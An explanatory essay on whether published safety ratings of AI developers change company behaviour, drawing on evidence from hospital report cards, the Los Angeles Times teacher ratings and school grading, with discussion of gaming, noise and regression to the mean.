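# Published safety ratings of AI developers: effects on conduct, hiring and money

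## How publishing a rating could change an AI developer

A safety rating of an AI developer is a score, grade or rank that an outside body publishes for how carefully the company builds, tests and releases its AI systems. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gives nine companies letter grades in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), which it publishes twice a year. In July 2026 the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and three companies failed, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose about their models. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used its approach in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scoring 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government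 with 30 yes-or-no indicators. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%.

None of these raters can fine a company or stop a release. The Future of Life Institute hopes for "reputational pressure to meet higher standards", so a rating has to influence people outside the company or its own staff. Most evidence on whether this happens comes from outside AI, especially from hospitals and schools.

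### Selection and change

*Connections between quality measurement and improvement* (Berwick, James and Coye, 2003) describes two pathways by which publishing quality figures could improve American health care. In selection, people choosing between providers use the figures to pick better ones. In change, the provider alters how it delivers care. *Mechanisms and impact of public reporting on physicians and hospitals' performance* (Prang, Maritz and colleagues, 2021) explains that providers' wish to keep their market share links the two pathways, because managers have a reason to fix problems if patients might leave.

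For AI developers, selection would come from customers, job applicants, investors and government buyers. It can raise the average safety of AI use even if no developer improves. Suppose half of all AI use runs through a developer with a safety level of 40 and half through one with a level of 60, for an average of 50. If the safer developer's share rises to three quarters and neither developer's safety level changes, the average rises to 55.

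Customers generally have less reason to check an AI developer's safety rating than patients have to check a hospital's. A patient who picks a safer hospital benefits personally, but much of the harm that worries AI raters, such as a cyberattack carried out with a model's help, would fall on people who never chose the developer.

Even when the people choosing benefit from a better choice, their response to ratings tends to be modest. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010), a review of the economics of published quality information, covers several studies of American health insurance plans. In all of them, higher-ranked plans gained market share. But in one study, of retired federal employees, the ratings moved only 0.7% of people to a different plan, because hardly anyone reconsiders their plan. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person whose choice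 it changed, and $1.11 when averaged over everybody. People choosing a plan for the first time responded more. General Motors employees responded to the overall score and ignored the measures underneath it, which suggests that an AI developer's overall letter grade may matter far more than its six domain grades.

A rating can motivate people inside a company to change in several ways. *The Effects of Making Performance Information Public* (Bergman and Hill, 2015) lists some for teachers that carry over easily: a rating gives feedback to people who want to do better, affects their reputation and self-image, and shows their boss whom to pressure. A company also has to worry about regulation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) counts future policymakers among the people whom transparency informs. For example, the US government made car makers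 disclose rollover risk from 2000, and Dranove and Jin credit the disclosure with helping to bring about minimum rollover standards in 2005. An AI developer rated F might reasonably care more about a single legislator reading the rating than about many customers ignoring it.

A Wisconsin experiment provides the best evidence that embarrassment can work without pressure from customers. Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, describe how the health-policy researcher Judith Hibbard and her team used a report that ranked 24 hospitals on deaths and complications. For one set of hospitals, the team published the report on a website, in the local newspaper and in libraries. They gave a report privately to managers at a second set and nothing to a third. Hospitals in the public report made significantly greater efforts to improve than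 those that received one privately. Their managers did not expect to lose patients, and market shares did not change afterwards. Concern for their hospital's reputation drove the poor performers to act. Bevan and Hamblin treat reputation as a third pathway to improvement. It counts here as a motive for change because it can operate without anyone outside the organisation choosing differently.

Hibbard's team also proposed that a rating has an effect only if it ranks organisations, reaches a wide public, is easy to understand, and is repeated in later editions that show whose rank has changed. The AI Safety Index was clearly designed along these lines, although how widely it reaches the public is debatable.

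It is less clear how far the Wisconsin result generalises. Berwick and colleagues thought in 2003 that neither pathway worked reliably, because people choosing care lacked the skill and motivation to use the data and providers lacked the capacity to change. But Prang and colleagues reviewed 45 later studies of doctors and hospitals and found "moderate" evidence that public reporting prompts improvement work, informs choice and leads to better clinical outcomes. By "moderate" they mean that more than half of the studies showed a significant positive effect, which doesn't measure how large the effects were.

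### Why companies leave the grading to others

In theory, nobody should need an outside rater. Suppose that five developers have safety levels from 1 to 5, that each knows only its own level, and that any of them can prove it for free. The public assumes that a silent developer is average, at 3. The developer at level 5 loses by staying silent, so it publishes proof. The average among the silent developers is now 2.5, so the developer at 4 also gains by publishing. That lowers the average to 2, which leads the developer at 3 to publish, and so on until only the worst is silent and the public can infer its level. Economists call this unraveling, and Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each worked it out in 1981.

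The argument that firms will disclose their quality voluntarily often fails in practice. It assumes that quality lies on a single scale, that proving it costs nothing, and that the audience pays attention and thinks the worst of anyone who keeps quiet. Dranove and Jin give the example of American health maintenance organisations (insurers that run their own networks of doctors), only half of which disclosed their quality through the industry's accreditor. Cost was not the main reason, since some submitted their data and then told the accreditor not to name them in the publication. Even a good performer may hesitate to publish a flattering score, because the public will then expect to see the next one, which may be lower through bad luck alone.

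Some AI developers also withhold information. Four of the nine companies in the July 2026 AI Safety Index did not answer the institute's survey: Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, according to *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, an AFP wire story published by NDTV. An outside rater can still grade such companies from public documents, but it has to decide how to treat missing information. Wang and colleagues gave a company 0 on an indicator whenever they found no sufficient public evidence from the company itself. Their rule assumes the worst about silence, which is the assumption that unraveling depends on. This is a good way to encourage disclosure, but a 0 is a rather poor measure of safety. Eleven of the 16 companies scored 0 on protecting model weights (the trained numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), and the researchers concede that a company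 may keep quiet about its defences for security reasons.

Outside raters have interests of their own. Before the 2008 financial crisis, bond issuers chose and paid the agencies that graded their bonds, which gave the agencies a motive to be generous. A rater that takes no money from the companies it grades avoids this problem, but Dranove and Jin point out that concerns about career and reputation can also bias an independent analyst's judgement.

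### Gaming, discouragement and complacency

A developer can raise its score without becoming safer. For example, it could publish a longer safety framework (its policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them) but run the same tests as before. A milder kind of gaming is to shift effort towards whatever the rater reports, as US nursing homes did. The government collected data on many aspects of their care but published data on only some of them. In a study that Dranove and Jin discuss, the published aspects improved by a statistically insignificant amount after publication began, while the unpublished ones got worse. There was no sign that the homes had put in more resources overall, and residents may well have been worse off.

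A rating can even mislead people if the rater doesn't check what it certifies. The same review cites a study by Benjamin Edelman of TRUSTe, a seal for trustworthy websites, which found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Evidently, the seal was most useful to sites that had something to hide. A grade based mainly on companies' own documents could have the same problem.

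Ratings may also discourage people. Bergman and Hill mention the stress of a bad public score, which can reduce effort, and the risk that an outside reward weakens the wish to do the job well for its own sake. Discouragement is worse when a rating depends partly on luck. Hui, Jin and Liu discuss this problem in *Designing Quality Certificates*, using eBay's badge for top sellers. A badge based on buyers' reports is closer to what buyers care about, but chance affects those reports, and sellers who can't control the result have less reason to try. Basing the badge on inputs such as fast shipping avoids this problem, and eBay moved its criteria towards inputs in 2016. Raters of AI developers face the same choice between measuring what companies do, such as running tests and publishing policies, and measuring outcomes, such as accidents and misuse. Serious accidents are rare enough that a year's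 record may be mostly luck.

The danger for top-rated developers is complacency. Bergman and Hill raise the possibility that highly rated teachers ease off when they learn that they are well ahead of their peers, and a company that ranks first in its industry with a C+ might conceivably do the same. This is hard to test, because well-rated organisations tend to score lower the next time even if they have not eased off.

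### How much of a score is quality

To see why, split the score in two:

score = quality + error

Quality is the thing that the rater wants to measure. Error is the noise: chance, missing information and the rater's own judgement. If quality and error are unrelated, the reliability of the rating is

r = var(quality) / (var(quality) + var(error))

where "var" stands for variance, the square of the standard deviation (SD). A rating with r = 1 is all quality and one with r = 0 is all noise.

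Real ratings can be very noisy. Dranove and Jin report that the US Medicare programme could mark only 3% of hospitals as clearly better or worse than the rest, because deaths in hospital are so rare. They also cite Lisa Iezzoni, who got markedly different rankings of providers from the same outcomes data when she changed her adjustment for how ill the patients were.

Suppose a rating has r = 0.5 and its scores have an average of 0 and an SD of 1. Quality and error then each have a variance of 0.5. If an organisation scores −2, the best guess is that quality and error each contributed −1, because they vary equally. (This is exact if both are normally distributed.) If its quality stays the same and the new error is independent of the old one, the new error has an expected value of 0. The organisation's expected score in the next edition is therefore −1, a rise of 1 SD without any change in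 quality.

This is regression to the mean. In general, the expected next score is r times the present one. Under the bell-curve assumption, the organisation has about an 88% chance of scoring better than −2 the second time. An organisation at +2 has an expected next score of +1. So noise in a rating is enough to make the worst-rated organisations tend to improve and the best-rated tend to slip, which is the same pattern that embarrassment at the bottom and complacency at the top would produce.

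A larger sample shrinks the variance of the error, which raises r and so weakens regression to the mean. Dranove and Jin therefore go too far when they write that a larger sample reduces sampling error but does nothing about regression to the mean. However, more data can't remove the effect of a one-off shock that hits the whole organisation in a given year.

Some errors recur in every edition, so they do not regress toward the mean. If a developer keeps its security practices secret, a rater who relies on public documents will mark it down each year. A framework that fits one kind of company badly will also misjudge those companies each time. Mistral, which came last in July 2026, may be an example. It told AFP that the index did not suit its approach of releasing models for anyone to download and modify. In each row below, quality makes up half of the variance, r is 0.5, and the organisation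 starts from a score of −2.

| Variance of lasting error | Variance of fresh error | Expected next score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −1 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −2 |

The rating in the bottom row is just as unreliable as in the top row, although its stable scores might reassure a rater. Stability between editions shows only that the error new to each edition is small.

### Credit for real improvement

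Noise also reduces the credit a developer gets for becoming safer. Suppose a developer scores −2 on a rating with r = 0.5. An audience that accounts for the noise will estimate the developer's quality at −1. If the developer then improves by one full SD, its score rises to −1. The audience can't tell whether effort or luck raised the score, so it revises its estimate only to −0.5. The developer gets credit for half of its improvement, and more generally for a fraction r of it.

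If each unit of good opinion is worth a fixed sum in sales and recruitment, halving r halves the return on safety work. In the simplest textbook case, where the cost of effort rises with its square, the company will also do half as much safety work. An audience that can't tell honest effort from gaming discounts both by the same factor, so discounting doesn't favour honest effort. An audience that takes grades at face value would give full credit for improvement, but also for luck and gaming.

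The effect is even smaller when people already have opinions about the developer, because it then depends on how uncertain they still are about its quality. If that uncertainty has a variance of 0.1 and the error variance stays at 0.5, they move their opinion by only 0.1/0.6, or a sixth, of any surprise in the score. This fits Dranove and Jin's finding, across the studies they review, that consumers respond when a ranking differs from what they believed before. A grade might therefore change a little-known developer's standing more than a famous one's.

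Averaging several editions of a rating makes it more reliable if each edition's errors are independent, but it does not reduce errors that persist from one edition to the next. If a single edition has reliability r and the errors are independent, the average of k editions has reliability kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r = 0.5, two editions give 0.67 and four give 0.8. For a rating published twice a year, four editions take two years, and the companies will have changed in that time.

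### What a study has to rule out

If the lowest-rated developers score better a year after publication, publication may be the cause, but so may regression to the mean or another event that year, such as a new law or a frightening accident. A before-and-after comparison can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers need a comparison group of organisations that would have changed in the same way if nothing had been published, and random assignment is the surest way to get one. Of the 45 studies that Prang and colleagues reviewed, 9 were experiments. Researchers who can't randomise mostly rely on two other designs.

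Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group with published ratings with the change in a group without them. If the first group goes from 40 to 55 and the other from 42 to 52, the estimated effect is 15 − 10 = 5. The groups can start at different levels, but they must have been on the same trend, and nothing else may have affected only one of them. The United Kingdom allowed a rough comparison of this kind in the early 2000s. Each of its countries set ambulance services a target of reaching 75% of the most urgent calls within 8 minutes. Only England made the target part of a public "star rating", and only England met it. Bevan and Hamblin credit the threat to reputation, and because they compare whole countries, good and bad luck within each should roughly cancel. But the chief executive of an English service with no stars also risked losing the job, a threat no AI rater can make.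 Bevan and Hamblin also found gaming in the English figures.

Regression to the mean reappears whenever a researcher sorts organisations by score and asks whether the worst gained on the best. Bergman and Hill studied the *Los Angeles Times*'s publication of individual teachers' ratings in 2010. As a check, they ran their analysis on the previous school year as if the ratings had been published then. Low-rated teachers appeared to improve and high-rated ones to decline, by more than in the real publication year. Because no ratings had yet been published, the cause was almost certainly regression to the mean. A sound study avoids this problem by sorting organisations by one measurement and tracking change with others whose errors are independent of it, or by comparing low scorers whose ratings became public with equally low scorers whose ratings did not.

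Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cutoff. In its first release, the newspaper included only teachers who had taught at least 60 pupils with usable test scores. A teacher with 61 such pupils is much like one with 59, except that the public could look up only the first. The researcher fits one line to the outcomes below the cutoff and another to those above it, and the jump between the lines at 60 is the effect of publication. Luck and other events that year affect both sides equally. The design fails if people can control which side of the cutoff they fall on. Bergman and Hill found no sign of this. The teachers did not know about the rule, and those on either side of the cutoff had similar experience and ratings.

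Even so, the researchers could use the publication cutoff only to study which pupils ended up with which teachers. After publication, pupils with high test scores moved towards the highly rated teachers whose names were public. Classes on the two sides of the cutoff were therefore no longer alike, and a jump in test results would have reflected both better teaching and stronger pupils. To measure changes in teaching, the researchers had to use difference-in-differences, which is a less clean test.

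Both designs are hard to apply to AI developers. Nine companies are too few to compare those on either side of a cutoff, and a rater that covers all the leading developers leaves no similar unrated group. Falling standards would not show that the ratings had no effect. Axios reported that the index's reviewers said in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause, but without the ratings the companies might have dropped more of them, or dropped them sooner. The effect would be easier to test on smaller developers. A rater could grade several dozen of them, publish a randomly chosen half of the grades and send the rest privately to the companies' managers, much as Hibbard's team did with the hospitals.

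## A newspaper's ratings of Los Angeles teachers, 2010

In August 2010 the *Los Angeles Times* published ratings of about 6,000 named third- to fifth-grade teachers in a free online database. Like the raters of AI developers, the newspaper had no authority over the people it rated. It could embarrass teachers, but it couldn't dismiss them or change their pay. An arbitrary cutoff left some teachers unrated, which gave researchers a comparison group that most ratings don't provide.

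### How the newspaper rated teachers

The newspaper did not need the consent of the school district or the teachers' union, because it got seven years of test results through a public records request. The results comprised about 1.5 million pupil records, according to The Hechinger Report's *Grading the teachers*. The newspaper hired Richard Buddin, an economist at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, to analyse them. He estimated each teacher's "value-added", which is how much better or worse the teacher's pupils did than predicted. The newspaper then sorted the teachers into five equal bands, from "least effective" to "most effective".

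Briggs and Domingue (2011), in *Due Diligence and the Evaluation of Teachers*, a critique for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, set out the model in plain terms. It amounts to this:

score this year = a × score last year + adjustments for four facts about the pupil + teacher's effect + chance

The four facts are the pupil's sex, whether they are still learning English, whether they qualify for federal help aimed at poor children, and whether they joined the district after kindergarten. Suppose that last year's score and these facts predict that a pupil will score at the district average, and the pupil scores 0.3 SD above it. In the model, the extra 0.3 comes from the teacher and from chance. A teacher's value-added score is the average of these differences across all the pupils they have taught, which partly cancels out good and bad luck. Buddin estimated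 that a teacher one SD better than average raised pupils' scores by 0.18 SD in reading and 0.27 SD in maths.

The ratings nearly met the conditions that Hibbard's team proposed for an effective rating. They ranked teachers in bands that were easy to understand, and the newspaper released a new edition in May 2011. They also reached a wide public, with more than 230,000 page views of the database by the end of its first afternoon, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Teachers blast L.A. Times for releasing effectiveness rankings*. The information was new even to the teachers, because the district had never calculated such scores.

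### How much of a rating was noise

The ratings would have been fairly reliable if the only source of error were sampling error, the luck of having a good or bad set of pupils. Buddin's raw value-added scores had a standard deviation of 0.210 in reading and 0.297 in maths, which fell to 0.181 and 0.268 after he removed the variation due to sampling error. Squaring the ratio of the adjusted figure to the raw one gives a reliability of about 0.74 in reading and 0.81 in maths. But these reliability figures include as teacher quality anything that stays with a teacher from year to year, such as a tendency for the strongest pupils to be in the same teacher's class.

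Briggs and Domingue tested for that problem with a method from the economist Jesse Rothstein. They used the model to estimate fourth-grade teachers' effects on their pupils' third-grade scores, which those teachers couldn't have influenced. In reading, the apparent effect on third-grade scores (an SD of 0.223) was as large as the effect on fourth-grade scores (0.221). In maths it was smaller, at 0.211 against 0.298, but still large. Evidently, something the model left out both predicted test scores and influenced which class a pupil joined.

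To see how much this mattered, they built a second model that added a longer history of each pupil's scores, the influence of classmates, and differences between schools. Only 46.4% of teachers kept the same band in reading, and 60.8% in maths. Shuffling teachers at random among five equal bands would leave 20% in place, so the two models' ratings matched much more often than chance, but still depended heavily on the choice of model. The second model isn't necessarily right either. If better teachers are concentrated in certain schools, for example, adjusting for the school will remove some real differences in quality.

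The bands also suggested more precision than the data could support. Briggs and Domingue found that between 43% and 52% of teachers were statistically indistinguishable from average, but the newspaper called only the middle fifth "average". They estimated that it had probably misclassified teachers in about 22% of its published reading ratings and 14% of its published maths ratings.

For the second edition, Buddin used a better model and the newspaper showed error margins. Durso (2012), in *An Analysis of the Use and Validity of Test-Based Teacher Evaluations*, tested the stability of those ratings by splitting six years of data into two three-year periods. Only 40% of teachers in English and 45% in maths fell into the same band in both periods. In English, 7% moved by three bands or more, for example from "least effective" to "more effective". These figures somewhat understate the stability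 of the published ratings, which used up to seven years of data. But parents want to know how a teacher will do next year, and the longer record did not help much with that. A rating based on up to six years of data correctly predicted the following year's band for 40% of teachers in maths and 30% in English.

Bacher-Hicks, Kane and Staiger (2014), however, found that value-added scores were valid predictors of achievement in Los Angeles. They tested whether a grade's results rose by as much as the score predicted when a high-scoring teacher joined that grade. They repeated an analysis that other economists had designed for New York City, so their result supports value-added scores in general more than it supports Buddin's 2010 model. The newspaper reported that Briggs and Domingue had confirmed its "broad conclusions". One of the two researchers replied, through the National Education Policy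 Center, that they had confirmed only that teachers' estimated effects vary a lot.

### Which pupils went to highly rated teachers

The union warned that parents would scramble to get their children into the classes of "effective" teachers. Research by Bergman and Hill suggests that something like this happened. Buddin had rated teachers on both sides of the 60-pupil cutoff for publication, so they compared teachers with 60 to 79 tested pupils, whose ratings were published, with teachers with 40 to 59, whose ratings were not.

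Publication shifted stronger pupils towards higher-rated teachers, without changing the average strength of a teacher's pupils. For each standard deviation (SD) that a teacher was rated above average, publication raised the average previous-year score of the teacher's new pupils by 0.26 SD in maths and 0.18 SD in English. These estimates are imprecise. The plausible range in maths is about 0.06 to 0.46, and the English result is significant only at the 10% level. The same comparison for the school year before publication showed no such pattern, which makes it more likely that the ratings were responsible.

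Most of the movement was between classrooms in the same school. Teachers who outscored colleagues in the same grade attracted strong pupils. Once Bergman and Hill accounted for this lead, a teacher's standing in the district made no significant difference. They could not tell who caused the moves. Ambitious parents may have lobbied for a particular class, or head teachers may have reassigned pupils. Chalkbeat's *Eight years ago, the L.A. Times published teachers’ ratings* (2018) suggests that highly rated teachers may also have pushed to teach the best pupils.

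However it happened, this sorting had no obvious benefit for the average pupil. A class has a limited number of places, so a strong pupil who gets one usually displaces another, whereas a popular AI developer can serve more customers. The sorting may also have made later ratings less accurate. If a value-added model does not fully adjust for the strength of a teacher's pupils, sending strong pupils to highly rated teachers will help those teachers keep their high ratings.

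Imberman and Lovenheim (2016), in *Does the market value value-added?*, used difference-in-differences to test whether house prices rose near schools that did well in the ratings. They found no response to the value-added rank of either the school or its teachers. Buyers in Los Angeles did take schools into account, since houses cost more where test scores were higher. In a 2014 version of the paper, they note that the information was new, widely publicised and easy to get, and suggest that homeowners may not have understood value-added scores.

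Buyers may also have had good reasons to ignore the ratings. A family that moves house for a school will use it for years, and the ratings were poor at predicting even the next year's performance. Living in the right area also doesn't guarantee a place in a particular teacher's class. Asking the head teacher for a different class is much easier than moving, so it isn't surprising that the ratings could affect which classes pupils were in without affecting house prices.

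### Whether teaching improved

One teacher whom the newspaper had rated among the least effective wrote in response that she supposed she had "more room for improvement". Another teacher said she was proud to be "less effective", because she had chosen to teach to her pupils' emotional and academic needs.

On average, publication had no detectable effect on test results. Using difference-in-differences, Bergman and Hill found that pupils whose teachers' ratings were published did 0.017 SD worse in maths and 0.003 SD better in English, relative to pupils whose teachers' ratings were not. Neither figure is significantly different from zero, and the margins of error rule out an average gain of much more than 0.01 SD in maths or 0.025 SD in English.

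This comparison would miss any improvement that published and unpublished teachers shared, because the difference between them would still be zero. Teachers whom the newspaper left out in 2010 might well have worried about the next edition, which could have led them to try harder too. In 2011 the newspaper lowered the cutoff to 10 pupils and published ratings for nearly everyone.

Gains in some bands and losses in others could also average to zero, so Bergman and Hill looked at the bands separately. The table gives their estimates for the lowest and highest bands, in SDs of pupils' scores. An asterisk marks significance at the 1% level. The placebo column shows their check on the year before publication.

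| | Placebo, 2009–10 | First year, 2010–11 | Both years, 2010–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest band, maths | +0.058* | +0.009 | +0.046* |
| Lowest band, English | +0.040* | +0.021 | +0.052* |
| Highest band, maths | −0.027 | −0.064* | −0.069* |
| Highest band, English | −0.057* | −0.004 | −0.036* |

The right-hand column seems to show that publication improved the worst teachers and made the best ones worse. Gains of around 0.05 SD would be worth having because, given how much teachers differ, they would move a teacher up by about a sixth of an SD of teaching quality in maths and somewhat more than a quarter in English.

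But the placebo column shows almost the same pattern. The false gains in the lowest band are larger than the first-year gains in both subjects, and in maths they also exceed the two-year gain. The ratings used results up to spring 2009, so regression to the mean would have raised the lowest band's results in 2009–10.

Bergman and Hill argue that this bounce was over by the time the newspaper published. Bad luck in 2009 would make 2009–10 look like an improvement, but it should not affect the change from 2009–10 to 2010–11. To check, they estimated how fast luck fades. They modelled a teacher's value-added score in year t as

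V(t) = V(t−1) + λ(µ − V(t−1)) + chance

where µ is the teacher's long-run average and λ is the speed of return to it. If λ is 0, a lucky year raises the teacher's score permanently. If λ is 1, its effect has vanished by the next year. They estimated λ at 1.04 in maths and 1.05 in English.

These estimates are probably a little too high. Bergman and Hill calculated µ from the same few years of scores, so a lucky year raises a teacher's average and makes the other years look like a fall below it. Their more direct check is more convincing. They calculated ratings from data that stopped two years before the results they were studying, and tested whether these ratings predicted changes in test scores before publication. They didn't in maths, and there was a small effect in English in one of the two years.

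So regression to the mean probably does not distort the first-year results much. The only clear effect was that pupils of top-rated teachers did 0.064 SD worse in maths. When Bergman and Hill dropped pupils with perfect scores, who had no room to improve, the relationship between ratings and changes in maths scores hardly changed, so the decline was not just a result of such pupils moving into these teachers' classes. The teachers may have made less effort after learning how far ahead they were, or put more of their time into things that the tests don't measure. But their English results did not fall, which is hard to reconcile with a general loss of motivation.

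The two-year results are much weaker evidence, although Bergman and Hill defend them with the same argument. For 2011–12 they appear to have used the ratings from the newspaper's second edition, which included test results from 2009–10, the baseline year for measuring later changes. A teacher who was lucky that year would get a higher rating and then seem to decline. The two-year gap doesn't remove this bias, because the luck is in the baseline itself. The placebo test has the same problem, which could explain why the two columns look so similar.

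The second year also lacked an unpublished group for comparison, because the database now included nearly every teacher. In spring 2011 the district privately gave teachers and principals its own value-added scores. Bergman and Hill cite a randomised experiment in which schools' test results rose after principals privately received their teachers' value-added scores, mainly because low-performing teachers left. Any real improvement in 2011–12 might therefore have come from the district's scores rather than the newspaper's.

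When Bergman and Hill followed the pupils into the next grade, a teacher's published rating no longer affected the pupils' performance. Effects that disappear within a year are less valuable, and they might reflect changes in test preparation more than in what pupils learned.

All these performance results come from the 2015 working paper. When Bergman and Hill published the study in a journal in 2018, the abstract reported the sorting of pupils but did not mention performance. Chalkbeat, describing that version, wrote that they had found no clear evidence that teachers improved.

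### A more favourable estimate

Pope (2019), in *The effect of teacher ratings on teacher performance*, studied the same release and found that scores rose in both maths and English among pupils of low-rated teachers, but changed little or not at all among pupils of high-rated teachers. If that is right, publication raised performance overall. Chalkbeat reports that Pope found no evidence that teachers had raised scores by teaching to the test. He also found no effect on which pupils were in which classes.

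Pope compared the same teachers before and after publication and used the newspaper's delay in releasing the ratings to account for regression to the mean. The effects of luck in the rated years should fade in 2009–10, before anyone had seen the ratings, while a response to publication could begin only in 2010–11. A further rise among low-rated teachers in 2010–11 is therefore hard to attribute to luck.

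Because this approach doesn't use unpublished teachers as a comparison group, it can detect improvement that published and unpublished teachers shared. But it can confuse the effect of publication with that of anything else that began to affect low-rated teachers at about the same time. Low-rated teachers in Los Angeles had reason to worry about more than embarrassment. Within weeks, the district announced its own scores and said that it might use them to direct training to struggling teachers. It also agreed to negotiate with the union over a new evaluation system, in which senior officials wanted value-added to count for at least 30%. The newspaper's series seems to have prompted the district to act, so one could count these changes as an indirect effect of publication, but they would not follow from a rating that the teachers' employer ignored.

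The two studies may disagree about sorting because they covered different teachers. Bergman and Hill's estimate applies to teachers close to the cutoff, who had taught only 40 to 79 tested pupils in the period. Parents probably knew less about them than about teachers with a longer record, and a rating changes opinions most when people know little. Among all the teachers with published ratings, most of whom were better known, the same effect could be too small to detect. Bergman and Hill's result may also have been partly luck, since its margins of error are wide. Jonah Rockoff, an economist at Columbia University who has studied value-added scores, told Chalkbeat that he found both studies credible.

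Although the ratings were noisy and many teachers resented them, neither study found that a bad public rating made teachers worse, or that a good one made them better still. The evidence that low-rated teachers improved is moderately good. It comes mainly from Pope, because Bergman and Hill's cleaner first-year estimates for the lowest band are close to zero, though with margins of about 0.03 to 0.04 SD either way, they are compatible with a small gain.

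Pope also found that the newspaper's ratings of whole schools had no additional effect on test scores. The school ratings came out together with the teachers' ratings and drew on the same tests, so school ratings might still have an effect on their own. But a poor school rating embarrasses nobody in particular, and a safety grade for a company of several thousand people may have the same weakness.

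It is unclear whether the ratings drove teachers away. Bergman and Hill's working paper estimated how many left the district, but with a margin of error of about 12 percentage points, too wide to support a conclusion. Chalkbeat reports that the 2018 version found a spike in turnover that lasted one year, while Pope found no effect on turnover. These findings don't show whether any teachers who left were the ones a district would want to keep.

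The ratings also affected what later raters could publish. New York City released value-added scores for 18,000 teachers in 2012, and local newspapers put them online. Chalkbeat reports that New York and Virginia have since barred the public release of such data, and that news organisations have become more reluctant to publicise it.

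## School grades and league tables

School grades are more like safety ratings of AI developers than teacher ratings are, because they cover a whole organisation. American states and the British government began publishing school grades and rankings widely in the 1990s. Some punished schools for low grades and others relied mostly on publicity, so comparing them gives some idea of the effect of each.

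### Why small schools come first and last

Kane and Staiger (2002), in *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures*, estimated how much of a school's test results is noise. Only 10–15% of the variance in American pupils' scores lies between schools, and the median elementary school has 69 pupils in each grade. If pupils' scores have a variance of 1, with 0.12 of it between schools and 0.88 within them, chance differences in which 69 children are in the grade add 0.88/69, or about 0.013, to the variance of a school's average. The average then has a reliability of about 0.9, but its margin of error is still about 0.22 either way, which is large compared with the SD of schools' true averages, 0.35. A school that scores exactly in the middle could plausibly belong anywhere from the 26th percentile to the 74th. Kane and Staiger's own estimate is roughly the 25th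 to the 75th.

Other sources of noise include a disruptive pupil, who can hold back a whole class, and a dog barking outside during the test, which can lower everybody's score. Kane and Staiger estimated the total noise by checking whether schools that improved in one year fell back in the next. If a school's quality is constant and its errors in three successive years are e1, e2 and e3, its score changes by e2 − e1 and then by e3 − e2. A lucky second year raises the first change and lowers the second by the same amount, so across many schools the two changes have a correlation of −0.5. If all changes are lasting and one year's change doesn't predict the next, the correlation is 0. For fourth-grade maths in North Carolina it was −0.37, so about three quarters (0.37/0.5) of the variance in year-to-year changes was temporary.

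The scores themselves were much steadier, with only about 13% of their variance temporary. However, much of the rest may come from which families live near the school, which would be a lasting error in any rating of the school's work. Measuring how much the same pupils gain over a year removes some of that error, but 39% of the variance in gains was temporary, so switching to this fairer measure may well make ratings noisier.

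Noise is worst in small schools. In North Carolina, average maths gains did not differ significantly between small and large schools, but the variance among the smallest tenth of schools was more than four times that among the largest tenth. Four times the variance means twice the standard deviation, so a result three standard deviations above average for a large school is only 1.5 above average for a small one. If results follow a bell curve, about 1 in 15 small schools will do that well, compared with 1 in 740 large ones. The same odds apply to equally bad results.

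Each year the state held a banquet for teachers at the 25 schools with the largest gains. Over four years, 27.7% of the smallest schools made the list at least once, 23 times the rate among the largest schools. At the other extreme, all but one of the elementary schools that received a state assistance team were among the smallest 40%. The banquet therefore gave staff at large schools little incentive to improve.

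People readily find explanations for this kind of luck. In 1999 Provincetown, where only 22 pupils took the test, showed the biggest improvement in Massachusetts, and the *Boston Globe* ran a long article on how it had changed its teaching. Congress nearly made a similar mistake in 2001, when early versions of the No Child Left Behind Act would have required schools to improve every year. Other states envied North Carolina's progress in the 1990s, but fewer than 2% of its schools improved in both reading and maths five years running.

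Kane and Staiger recommend averaging scores over several years. A weighted average of past scores explained more than twice as much of schools' later performance as a single year's score did, and in most cases a simple average achieved over half of that gain. An AI developer rated on a handful of documents is in much the same position as a small school, and a sudden jump or fall in its grade deserves the same suspicion.

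### Florida's F grades

Florida began grading its schools from A to F in 1999. The state inspected schools with a D or an F, required regular progress reports from them, and gave them extra help such as advice and reading coaches. If a school got an F in two years out of four, its pupils could use a publicly funded voucher at a private school or move to a better-rated public one.

Seventy schools got an F in the first year, four in the second and none in the third. The state credited the threat of vouchers with large improvements, but Figlio and Rouse, in *Do Accountability and Voucher Threats Improve Low-Performing Schools?*, found that much of the apparent effect may have had other causes. Regression to the mean would have helped the worst schools in any case. Schools also learned that they could avoid an F by doing well enough in just one of reading, writing and maths. Failing schools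 made their biggest gains in writing, one of the easier subjects to improve quickly.

A rule change in 2002 allowed a much better test. Florida announced its new grading formula on 5 March, when pupils were already taking their exams, so schools had almost no chance to adjust. Sixty schools got an F that summer. Of the elementary schools that would have got a D under the old formula, 15% got an F under the new one.

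*Feeling the Florida Heat?* (Rouse, Hannaway and colleagues, 2007) used regression discontinuity to compare elementary schools that got an F with those that had nearly the same grade points but a better grade. It also compared pupils at each school with the previous year's pupils, who had moved on before the school could respond. An F raised pupils' scores by 0.06 to 0.14 SD in maths and 0.06 to 0.10 SD in reading in the first year, and the effects were still there three years later. The estimates depend on only 35 elementary schools that got an F, but the design deals with regression to the mean much better than the state's own comparison did.

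The researchers also surveyed the principals of every regular public school in Florida, before and after the new grades. Schools with an F focused more on weak pupils, spent more time on teaching, reorganised the school day, gave teachers more resources and reduced the principal's control. Together with other policies in the survey, these changes accounted for more than 15% of the gains in reading and more than 38% in maths, although the figures depend on the statistical model. In the version published in 2013, Rouse and colleagues claim only that the changes explain "a portion" of the gains. The rest could be due to harder work, changes the survey missed, or gaming.

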